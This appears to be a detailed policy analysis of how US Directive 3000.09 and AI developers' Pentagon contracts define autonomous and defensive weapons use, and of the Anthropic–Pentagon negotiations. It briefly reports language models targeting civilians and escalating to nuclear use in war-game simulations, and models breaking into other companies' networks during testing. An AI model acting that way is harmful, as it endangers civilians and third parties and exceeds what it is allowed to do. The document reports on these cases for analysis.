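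Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised ones used for local defence. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need", though the Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or mines. It does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency either, as Human Rights Watch (2023) points out, although the agency has played an active part in the use of armed drones.

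### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon under the directive must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government kept this standard vague on purpose. In a 2018 white paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, American officials called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and the function within a weapon.

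A commander can exercise the judgment before launch. For instance, they might study a valley, conclude that only enemy vehicles are in it, and send in a weapon that may attack any vehicle there for 30 minutes. The commander has decided where, when and why to use force, though nobody chooses the individual targets. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the standard requires neither manual control of the weapon nor a human in the loop.

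Officials often describe the directive as stricter than it is. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Horowitz (2025), who was the Pentagon official in charge of the directive's 2023 update, had already written in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that such a requirement "doesn't even exist". The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, had made the same point about the earlier version, writing in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The official may have meant that operators are in the loop in practice, which could be true, but the directive lets senior officials approve weapons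 that choose their own targets.

OpenAI's contract restricts autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, which the government distinguishes from control, so on a literal reading the directive never triggers the prohibition. OpenAI could reply that the agreement cites the directive alongside the prohibition, so both sides must have thought the directive required some form of human control. Senior officials might also demand such control when they approve a particular weapon. But the directive itself does not require a person to be in charge of each strike, so developers cannot rely on it to ensure this.

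Senators have tried to make the standard more specific. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require operators to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and fall back on manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The weapon would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. NOTUS nevertheless reported that the bill did not detail what human judgment would involve. The draft lists what a person needs to exercise judgment, but it does not specify how long or how carefully that person must think.

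### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which contains the order, calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but it leaves the definitions to the Pentagon. Annual review would be a big change. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, writes in *NOTEWORTHY* that the 2023 text was the first major update since 2012.

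No public sign of a new version had appeared by early December. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, since the law requires it only to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a change. The 2023 definitions are therefore the latest that outsiders can apply.

The Pentagon is preparing to use many more drones, so small changes to the definitions could soon affect many weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that officials want a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes to reach its first operational stage by October 2027.

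### The Red Cross and Chinese definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. In its 2021 position, a person activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile. The user therefore does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the strike will happen. This definition is close to the Pentagon's but also covers landmines, which the Pentagon exempts. The two institutions differ much more over how to regulate these weapons. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed to attack people, and to restrict the rest.

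China proposed a far narrower definition at UN talks in 2018. It listed five features: the weapon is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of circumstances, and learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would restrict them little. Adding an off switch to such a weapon would take it outside the Chinese definition, but the Pentagon would still call it autonomous.

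Just Security identifies disagreement over definitions as one reason that more than a decade of international talks has produced no binding treaty. States also have different priorities. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who acknowledged in 2023 that many delegations prioritized human control and added that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

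### A thousand targets in one day

A hypothetical case shows how far the wordings diverge. Only its scale, 1,000 targets in a day, is real, and comes from the first day of the Iran war. Suppose a language model reads intelligence reports and proposes the targets. Officers work in shifts around the clock, one at a time, and approve or reject each target before an aircraft bombs it. The officer on duty has about 86 seconds per target to read the file, check the location, consider nearby civilians and decide.

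Four variations on this example change one fact at a time. In the first, each strike goes ahead after 86 seconds unless the officer vetoes it. In the second, there is no officer, and the model sends its targets straight to the weapons. In the third, the model proposes areas to search and an officer approves each launch, but a drone running other software picks its own target after take-off. In the fourth, the model's only role was to write that drone's code months earlier.

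| Version | Directive 3000.09 | Red Cross | Anthropic's ban | OpenAI's clause | Google's clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer approves each target | Semi-autonomous at most | Not autonomous | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed if oversight is "appropriate" |
| Officer can only veto | Autonomous (operator-supervised) | Autonomous | Unclear | Forbidden only if law or policy requires human control | Allowed if oversight is "appropriate" |
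| No officer | Autonomous, if model and weapon count as one system | Autonomous, on the same condition | Banned | Forbidden only if law or policy requires human control | "Should not" happen |
| Drone picks its target after launch | Autonomous | Autonomous | Unclear | Probably allowed | Allowed if oversight is "appropriate" |
| Model only writes the drone's code | Drone is autonomous | Drone is autonomous | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed if oversight is "appropriate" |

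China's definition would cover these weapons only if they were also indiscriminate and impossible to stop. xAI's reported terms would allow any lawful version.

**The officer's 86 seconds.** In the original case, the approval step keeps the weapon from counting as autonomous. The directive expressly lets software identify possible targets and bring them to an operator's attention, provided that the operator keeps control of the decision to select them. It sets no minimum time for that decision, so an officer who approves all 1,000 targets without opening a file has still formally selected them. A reviewer could object under the human-judgment standard, which also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, and find that such a fast process does not allow an appropriate level of judgment.

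That objection holds only if the directive applies to the model. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and a program that drafts target lists on a server is not clearly part of a weapon. Just Security finds it unclear how to classify AI agents that plan operations. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The directive would then cover planning software, and the Pentagon would have to test it as part of a weapon.

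Only Google's reported wording mentions "target selection", so it fits this case best. But it permits the use with "appropriate human oversight and control", and Google and the Pentagon could disagree about whether 86 seconds meets that standard.

The officer has the same 86 seconds whether the weapon needs approval to strike or strikes unless vetoed. If the officer is overwhelmed, distracted or asleep, the strike goes ahead under the veto arrangement but not under the approval one, which is why the Pentagon and the Red Cross both treat the veto version as autonomous.

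Anthropic's position is harder to determine. Amodei objected to weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely", and the Pentagon could reasonably argue that an officer with a veto is not entirely out of the loop. The phrase in the court record, "lethal autonomous warfare", omits the word "fully", so it would give Anthropic a better argument.

With no officer involved, the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon is hard to apply. The model selects targets but carries no explosive, while the bomb flies to the coordinates it receives and selects nothing. Only the two together can "select and engage". The Pentagon could avoid its own definition by classifying them separately, although the bomb would not be semi-autonomous either, since no operator had selected its target. Treating the kill chain as one system would close this gap.

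Anthropic's ban would plainly apply here, because this is the use Amodei described and "warfare" is broad enough to cover the model and the bomb whether or not they form one weapon. OpenAI's model would now be acting independently, but OpenAI's prohibition would still apply only if a law or policy required human control.

Drones that choose their own targets already exist, or nearly so. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a Russian drone deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and according to Just Security it can reportedly choose and attack targets even where jamming cuts it off from an operator. If a language model assigns such drones to search areas and an officer approves each launch, the weapon is clearly autonomous, but the model does not choose what it hits. Because of the officer's approval, the model does not direct the drones "independently", even though assigning search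 areas might seem to fit "direct autonomous weapons", the activity that OpenAI's clause regulates.

Anthropic's terms ban this use if planning such a mission counts as using Claude in lethal autonomous warfare. The ordinary meaning of "warfare" suggests that it does, but Amodei's reason for the ban suggests that it doesn't. He argued that frontier models were not reliable enough "to power fully autonomous weapons", and this weapon runs on different software.

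The word "lethal" is also ambiguous. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare might cover only attacks meant to kill, or any attack likely to kill. For example, the Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and destroys radar transmitters, but it may also kill the people operating them. The Pentagon's directive avoids the problem by covering both lethal and non-lethal force.

A model that only writes a drone's software, and finishes months before the attack, is a tool of the weapon's manufacturer. The Pentagon must test the drone the same way no matter who wrote its software. OpenAI's clause on directing weapons does not restrict this work, because writing a program is not directing a weapon. Anthropic's public policy forbids weapons development, but its last offer to the Pentagon kept only the two bans, so to object, the company would have to argue that programming a drone is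 part of waging autonomous war. Of the three companies' terms, Google's phrase "used for" autonomous weapons most naturally covers programming, although the rest of the sentence is weak.

### Are language models reliable enough?

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons rests on a factual claim about current models, and some of the relevant facts are undisputed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that language models can act against the goals of the people who trained them or repeat mistaken judgments from their training data. The risk grows when a model acts with little or no supervision. In emails to the Pentagon, Amodei said the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing military expertise.

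Researchers have tested what AI models do when a simulation lets them use force. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three sometimes targeted civilian objects, with averages ranging from about one such strike per simulation for Gemini to more than three for Llama. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever chose to give way.

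These results justify caution about letting a model decide alone, but they don't measure the error rate of a military targeting system. The models were tested in invented crises, without an army's procedures, imagery or lawyers, and developers have since released stronger ones. The differences between models in Drinkall's study also suggest that findings about one model don't apply to another. For a contract, the useful figure would be how often a particular model, working with real intelligence data, proposes something that a careful analyst would reject.

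Even a low error rate matters at this scale. The number of wrong strikes in a day equals the number of proposed targets, times the share that are wrong, times the share of those errors that the officer misses. If 2 per cent of the model's 1,000 daily proposals are wrong and the officer catches half of the mistakes, ten wrong strikes go ahead. If a team of analysts without a model produces 40 targets a day and gets 5 per cent wrong, there are two wrong strikes. The model in this example is more accurate per target, even before the officer checks its work, but using it leads to five times as many wrong strikes because it proposes so many more targets.

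Some mistakes come from bad data rather than from the model. According to NOTUS, American forces struck a girls' school early in the Iran war that they had listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. A more capable model with the same outdated data might have proposed the same building. An officer with 86 seconds to review the target would probably have seen the same label and had no time to check it against a recent photograph.

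The Pentagon's directive requires it to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. It also requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, which is difficult with a language model. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. According to the Congressional Research Service, a weapon whose behaviour changes, for example through machine learning, must go through testing again. Developers now replace their models within months, so a weapon built around one could need retesting almost continuously, or would have to run on an outdated version.

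### The case for autonomy

People also make bad decisions about force. They get tired, misread screens and panic, and they tend to accept what a computer suggests, a habit psychologists call automation bias. The American government argued in a 2018 white paper that automating the identification, tracking and selection of targets can make strikes more accurate and endanger fewer civilians. If a tested machine makes fewer mistakes than the soldier it would replace, requiring the soldier to decide could lead to more deaths.

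The white paper, however, discusses automated weapons in general, and many of those have a narrow task. Engineers can test a seeker that recognises one type of radar against thousands of recorded signals. A general-purpose language model that weighs intercepted messages, maps and witness reports has a far more varied task, so the seeker's test results are little guide to how well the model would perform. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the revision of the directive, because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. It is reasonable to expect this of officers whose own troops could be hit, but it protects foreign civilians less, who have no say in the testing.

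The case for autonomous weapons is stronger in some situations than in others. A crew under attack from dozens of missiles may not have time to approve each interception, and a drone whose radio link has been jammed cannot receive an operator's approval. An opponent that accepts full autonomy could act faster than one that waits for human approval. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that American rules must account for what adversaries are about to bring to the battlefield.

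None of this applies well to the thousand targets. Most of them might be buildings, which the military could still strike 15 minutes later, and the officer's link to the aircraft works. The limit is 86 seconds per target because only one officer is on duty. With ten officers working at once, each target would get more than 14 minutes, and the military could still strike all 1,000 in a day.

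## Can defensive use be separated from offensive use?

Soldiers under missile attack may have no time to approve each shot, and even developers that restrict weapons work have been willing to help them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes the Altius drone, to improve American forces' defences against hostile drones. OpenAI's models would help operators notice, assess and respond to aerial threats more quickly. At the time, OpenAI's usage policy banned developing or using weapons, but the company said the partnership complied because it covered only defence against uncrewed aircraft.

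Some OpenAI employees objected within hours. According to the Washington Post, which saw messages from an internal forum, they asked how the company would stop the same technology from being used against piloted aircraft or for other military purposes. Some thought that defensive work still meant militarising AI. They noted that Skynet, the computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, also began as an air defence system.

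The practical objection is harder to answer. Software that detects a drone and guides an interceptor to it may need little change to guide the interceptor to a helicopter. The agreement therefore has to set the limit, and its drafters need a way to distinguish defensive use from offensive use.

### Four possible tests

A contract could define defensive use by the mission's purpose, the kind of target, where the effect occurs, or who attacked first. Each of these criteria can separate defensive from offensive use in easy cases.

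A use might count as defensive if the user's purpose is to protect someone. Commanders can sincerely claim this purpose for almost any operation. Bombing an airfield, for example, protects the cities its aircraft would have attacked. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes Hegseth's demand for access to Claude "for every LAWFUL purpose in defense of the Republic", a phrase that excludes nothing the Pentagon lawfully does. The answer also depends on whether one considers a single task or the whole campaign. A missile battery guarding an invading army's supply trucks has a defensive task in an offensive campaign. A developer rarely knows the plan, so it would have to rely on the customer's description of the purpose.

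A contract could define defensive use by its target, permitting use only against incoming weapons such as missiles and armed drones. This test is the easiest to check, because radar records and wreckage show what the system hit. But the other side also uses drones to defend itself. If American aircraft bombed a city and their escorts shot down the drones protecting it, those drones might all count as incoming weapons. The test would also forbid striking a launcher that was about to fire again, even if that were the only way to stop the next salvo.

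Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote in an email to Amodei that the Pentagon's world has "no distinction" between defensive and offensive weapons. *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes the email from the court record. Weapons often do serve both purposes. The US Navy's SM-6 missile can intercept aircraft and missiles, and it can also hit ships. But a contract can restrict how the navy uses a missile even if it can't classify the missile itself as offensive or defensive. The Pentagon also still uses both terms. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth created a manager for "unmanned offensive and defensive systems" in the summer of 2026. Putting both under one office does fit Michael's view that they have much in common, though.

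Defence could be defined by place, as effects at home or within a set distance of friendly forces. The United States keeps troops around the world, so a limit to American soil would leave many of them unprotected. A limit based on distance from troops would move with them into enemy territory. Missile defence doesn't fit either definition well. The Pentagon's planned Golden Dome shield would include interceptors in orbit, and an interceptor that hits a missile soon after launch does so over or near the country that fired it.

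One way to separate defensive from offensive use is to ask who attacked first. International law uses something like this test to decide whether a state may go to war, because the UN Charter preserves a right of self-defence against armed attack. The test is a poor guide to what a model may do once the war has started. If the victim of the first attack counts as the defender until peace returns, it could call nearly all its later operations defensive, including an invasion. The two sides also tend to disagree about when the fighting began.

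The law on how armies fight does not rely on the distinction between defence and offence. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. Under the treaty's definition, a crew shooting down a drone is carrying out an attack and must take precautions for civilians, as must a crew bombing the launch site. A contract that banned "autonomous attacks" without defining them could therefore ban autonomous interceptors, and a drafter who wanted to permit only defence would need a definition from another source.

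### A drone, its launch site and a strike

Suppose an armed drone flies at night towards the barracks of an American base abroad. A system built around an AI model recognises it and shoots it down with a laser while an operator watches. The system then works out that the drone came from a farm across the border, 40 kilometres away, and recommends that the base commander bomb the farm.

For the place test, assume that the contract permits effects within 10 kilometres of the base.

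| Test | Shooting down the drone | Tracing the launch site | Recommending a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defensive | Defensive | Defensive if the aim is to prevent another launch |
| Target | Defensive | Defensive, as the system attacks nothing | Not defensive |
| Place | Defensive | Defensive unless the system sends something across the border | Not defensive |
| Who attacked first | Depends on when the fighting began | Depends on when the fighting began | Depends on when the fighting began |

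Under the purpose test, every step is defensive if the commander wants to prevent another launch, and so is bombing the workshop that built the drone. Under the target test, the use stops being defensive when the system recommends the strike, because a farm is not an incoming weapon. The place test usually gives the same result, but if the system sends its own drone over the border to find the farm, the use stops being defensive at that step, one earlier than under the target test.

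The test of who attacked first doesn't separate the three steps. If the hostile drone began the fighting, all three are defensive. If American aircraft had bombed the drone's owners the week before, the owners could call their drone a response, and even shooting it down would not count as defensive.

Tracing the launch site is the difficult step for a contract because it produces only a set of coordinates. The system does the same calculation whether the base uses them to warn villages in the path of the next drone, to ask the local police to search the farm, or to bomb the farm. A contract could forbid the model to recommend the strike, but an officer could copy the coordinates into another program that recommends it.

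There is still a good reason to treat the strike differently from the shot. The laser fires at an object that sensors can track as it approaches, whereas the strike depends on an inference about where that object came from. Suppose the radar first detected the drone 10 kilometres from the base, and the system has to project its path back another 30 kilometres. A two-degree error in the drone's heading would move the estimated launch site by about a kilometre, possibly to a different farm. If the drone turned on the way, the error could be much larger. Shooting at the wrong object can also be disastrous, especially if it is an airliner, but the two decisions rest on different evidence and allow different amounts of time to check it.

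As far as the terms are known, Anthropic's ban concerns autonomy. A commander approves the strike but nobody approves each laser shot, so without an exception, the ban is more likely to cover the laser than the recommendation to bomb a farm. A contract limited to countering drones, as OpenAI described its work with Anduril, would instead permit the laser shot and exclude the strike, though the parties could argue over whether tracing the launch site was part of assessing the threat.

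### Replacing the adjective with a list

The distinction still has some use despite the hard cases, because other cases are clear. Using a laser to protect a barracks from an approaching drone is defensive, and sending a swarm to destroy a power station is offensive. A contract can permit the clear defensive uses by describing them, without using the word "defensive" as a test. The Pentagon already does something similar for its own weapons.

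The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires two rounds of approval from senior officials for most weapons that choose their own targets. A weapon for local defence can skip both if an operator supervises it and its targets are "materiel", meaning equipment such as missiles or boats. It must also be for protecting an installation with personnel, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board, from attacks that are either "time-critical", meaning too fast for a person to respond in time, or "saturation" attacks, which involve too many weapons for a person to handle. One example is the Phalanx gun on American warships, which can track and fire at incoming missiles by itself.

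The exemption removes only the senior review. The weapon must still pass realistic tests and allow appropriate human judgment. Pentagon procedures must also require officials to document why the weapon qualifies, both before development and before it enters service. The exemption depends on how the Pentagon intends to use the weapon, so the same gun would need senior review if the Pentagon meant to use it against people.

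The list of exempt weapons has grown. The Department of Defense's 2012 policy limited this kind of local defence to manned installations and to weapons on board manned platforms. The 2023 version also allows a networked weapon to protect a base from another location. It adds supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels, without repeating the condition that the attack be fast or overwhelming. The original list was easy to justify because people might die while an operator hesitated, but that reason does not apply to an attack on an empty drone.

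The addition also weakens the link to defence, because the Pentagon may deploy the protected drone anywhere. Suppose an American drone is bombing a city and an escort automatically destroys the radar guiding missiles towards the drone. On a literal reading, the escort is defending a deployed drone against a materiel target, so it might avoid senior review. A developer that copied the 2023 list into its contract would also accept this case, unless it left that item out.

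The Pentagon is also moving counter-drone weapons through its procedures faster. In October 2026, Hegseth issued a directive to speed up the work (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In November, he issued a corrected copy of guidance meant to reform the slow approvals for buying and fielding these weapons (Vincent, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). A developer that agrees to counter-drone work because it is the safest kind of weapons work should therefore expect less official delay before its model is in use, and probably less time to find mistakes.

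### Missile defence as an exception

Anthropic and the Pentagon tried to agree on exceptions during their talks, but their accounts of the result differ. Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that he described hundreds of drones descending on a sleeping base, with an AI system aiming a laser at them, and that Anthropic's team agreed to an exception. He then described a barrage of hypersonic missiles that left 90 seconds to respond. By his account, the team said this might be an exception too, but that the Pentagon should call each time it needed one.

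Michael repeated the claim in a sworn declaration, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarises. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call in real time for permission to cross one of the company's red lines. He also says that 20 people in the room heard it.

Anthropic called the story "patently false". Its spokesman told Semafor that every version of the contract language the company proposed would have let its models support "missile defense and similar uses" (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*). Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its Washington case, adds that the company never asked to approve the Pentagon's operational decisions.

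The details of the scenario vary. A defence official described a single intercontinental ballistic missile to the Washington Post, whose article The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). In an August interview transcribed in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026), Michael put the time available at two minutes instead of 90 seconds. People often misremember such details, so the differences don't show that he invented the remark.

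The accounts may also describe different things. Michael describes what someone said at a meeting, while Anthropic's spokesman also relied on what the company put in writing. Amodei could have offered a written exception for missile defence and still told officials to call about cases it did not cover. Michael also complained in August that the contract he inherited forbade using AI against a missile attack, which could be true even if every later draft permitted it. In any case, Albergotti reports that Amodei told Hegseth on 24 February that Claude could be used to automate missile defence.

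Michael's better argument to Anthropic was that he could not predict the future or know every exception for a department of three million people. A Pentagon official told Semafor, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." CDR Salamander, a military blogger who served at the headquarters of the NATO-led force in Kabul, compares Anthropic's terms with the "national caveats" that allied governments placed on their troops in Afghanistan. In his illustration, a district has 2,500 allied soldiers, but planners can send only 100 of them on combat missions. Such restrictions hinder operations even when nobody breaks them, because officers must plan around them.

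Much of this is an objection to approving exceptions one at a time or listing them too narrowly. The Pentagon's own local-defence rule covers any staffed installation facing any fast or massed attack, so the commander of a base that nobody mentioned during drafting would not have to call a supplier. The parties would need a new exception only for a new kind of use, and they could usually negotiate one while developing and testing the system. Anthropic's final terms also needed few exceptions because they prohibited only autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. The 25 pages of restrictions that Michael found in the earlier terms would have needed many more.

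But a list works only if its entries are specific. Anthropic's phrase "missile defense and similar uses" would let the Pentagon argue that destroying a launcher before it fires is similar to destroying the missile afterwards. A narrower clause could permit Claude, under an operator's supervision, to help detect, track and intercept weapons already in flight. It would exclude the farm but cover Michael's examples of a drone swarm and hypersonic missiles, as well as Golden Dome's orbital interceptors.

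### Finding flaws in software

The same approach is less effective in cyber operations, where defenders and attackers begin with the same work. For example, a program that opens image files might set aside memory for a title of 256 characters but never check the title's length. A longer title overwrites neighbouring memory, and a carefully written one can make the computer run instructions hidden in the file. An engineer repairing the program and an intruder exploiting it both need to know where the check is missing and what sort of file causes the failure.

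The work differs only in the next step, when the engineer adds the missing check and sends out an update, while the intruder refines the file until it reliably takes over a computer. Even then, the engineer may also need to build a working attack, because a software maker may ask for a demonstration before it accepts that a flaw is serious. The repair can also help intruders, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find what changed, then attack anyone who has not installed the update.

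Knowledge of a software flaw can serve both defense and offense. The US National Security Agency (NSA) found a flaw in Windows and built a tool, EternalBlue, to break into computers for espionage. The agency eventually warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. An unknown group published the tool the following month, and in May the criminal WannaCry attack used it to disable computers that still lacked the fix, including many in British hospitals.

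AI models can make the search much faster. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Anthropic was privately warning officials that the next advance would greatly increase both offensive and defensive cyber capabilities. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which offered its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic briefed senior officials before releasing Mythos outside the company and later gave government partners access. It also paid for work to secure critical software, at no cost to its national security customers.

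Anthropic offered the model in Project Glasswing for defensive work, but its terms for the Pentagon already permitted offensive cyber operations as of January 2026. The two positions are consistent, because Anthropic never made cyber offence one of its red lines for the Pentagon, and Project Glasswing was a decision about how to introduce a particularly capable model.

OpenAI's public statements could similarly mislead readers. A spokesperson told The Intercept that its tools supported "vital cyber defense efforts", but none of the contract clauses that OpenAI has published limits cyber work to defence. The 2025 agreements with all four developers list "cybersecurity" as an area for improving their models. The same article notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed cases in which their models broke into other companies' networks during testing, so the concern includes what models do themselves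 as well as what a skilled human might do with their findings.

The four tests are even weaker for cyber operations than for weapons. An attacker may route an intrusion through a hospital's computers in a neutral country, which makes the place and the first attacker hard to identify. Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities, so it has no local-defence list for them.

Consent is a more useful test. A contract could let the Pentagon use a model on any network whose owner has agreed, and forbid its use to enter other people's networks. A bank's hiring of specialists to break into its own systems would then count as defensive, even though the specialists use an intruder's methods. But anyone can look for flaws in their own copy of a widely used program without anyone else's consent, so the rule would not restrict finding flaws that could later be used to break into other people's networks.

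A developer can also choose who receives the model, but that gives it less control when one customer does both defensive and offensive work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports from around April that the NSA had begun deploying Mythos. The agency protects sensitive American networks and also breaks into foreign ones. If its staff use Mythos to find a software flaw, they can report it to the software's maker or pass it to colleagues who conduct intrusions, and the model does the same work either way.

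## How did the talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon fail?

Missile defence was one topic in a negotiation that the Pentagon began in September 2025 to change terms it had been working under for months, and that lasted until March 2026. Anthropic says in its appeal brief that, to its knowledge, the Pentagon did not object to the usage restrictions when it started using Claude Gov. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared the company for top-secret work while the restrictions were in force. The Pentagon did not demand "all lawful uses" until the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil.

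Emil Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August. He told Pirate Wires that he read the existing contracts and found that Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude to plan a kinetic strike (an attack with physical force, such as a bombing). He blamed Biden administration officials for signing the first deals, although Anthropic's direct agreement with the Pentagon dates from July 2025, six months into Trump's second term.

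Michael's complaint was reasonable, because planning attacks is an ordinary part of military work. Anthropic largely gave way on it during the talks and kept only its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

### Three months of emails

Between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026, Dario Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses, most of which became public on 30 June 2026 in Anthropic's lawsuit. Amodei explained why he wanted the two limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

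*Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reported that the talks then stalled for several weeks, partly because Amodei was ill in December. Michael wrote again on 14 January, hoping to hear Anthropic's "revised POV". Five days earlier, Hegseth had ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include lawful-use language, so Michael probably had less room to grant exceptions than in December.

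Amodei replied the next day and explained the same two limits in detail. According to Dellinger, Michael called his position "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles" before the lawyers drafted anything. Amodei objected that a promise to act lawfully would not be enough, because American law allows some domestic surveillance.

Michael wanted Anthropic to accept the general rule first and settle the wording later. Amodei did not object to most of the rule, but his acceptance depended on the wording of two exceptions. In a 15 February email, included in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), he wrote that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language".

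By then both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". A senior administration official complained in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* that the two limits left a considerable grey area. The official did not want to risk Claude unexpectedly blocking a use, but admitted it would be hard to replace quickly because other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work.

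### The telephone claim

The best-known accusation from the talks is Michael's claim that Anthropic told the Pentagon at the 4 December meeting to phone for exceptions. Anthropic denies this. Michael later used the accusation in a memorandum of 2 March 2026, where he wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The memorandum became the government's main justification for acting against the company.

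After Anthropic sued, Michael said in a sworn declaration that he had based this phrase on the December conversation. The district court found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had tried to restrict the chain of decisions except through its usage policy.

Even if Michael's account is accurate, "approval role" is misleading. He says that Anthropic offered to permit, case by case, something the contract otherwise forbade. The offer would have been useless to a crew with 90 seconds to respond, but it would have relaxed a restriction. Because Anthropic could not block Claude on the Pentagon's systems, a crew that fired first and called afterwards would have risked only a contract dispute.

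The Pentagon has a better argument about weapons design. Engineers must choose the software for a missile defence system years in advance, and government lawyers would be unlikely to approve a system that could operate legally only if a supplier gave permission by phone. A promise to be reasonable in an emergency would therefore not have helped, but the written exception that Anthropic says it offered would have.

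Nobody has established what Anthropic's leaders said at the 4 December meeting. The dispute matters less than it seems, because the Pentagon could have tested Anthropic's sincerity by accepting the written exception.

### The question about the Maduro operation

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, reportedly with some help from Claude, which the Pentagon used through Palantir's software. People were shot during the raid. The senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive later asked a Palantir executive, in a way that implied disapproval, whether Claude had been involved.

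Michael gave Pirate Wires a more serious account. He said the Anthropic executive wanted to know exactly how Claude had been used, which amounted to seeking classified information. He said the executive also implied that Anthropic might withdraw the software or add a safeguard if it disliked the answer, and that the Palantir executive was worried enough to tell the Pentagon. Michael called this the "trigger point" in the negotiation.

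Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with other companies "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". This denial does not rule out a conversation with Palantir about the raid. An engineer checking whether the model had worked properly might begin with the same question as an executive worried that it had helped to kill someone, and the person being asked might not know which concern was behind it.

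Michael did not hear the remark himself. In his declaration, he attributed it to an unnamed Anthropic executive. The district court noted that the record does not show whether the executive was concerned about Claude's performance, the morality or legality of its use, or something else. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use. Both sides accept that, before the government acted against Anthropic, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

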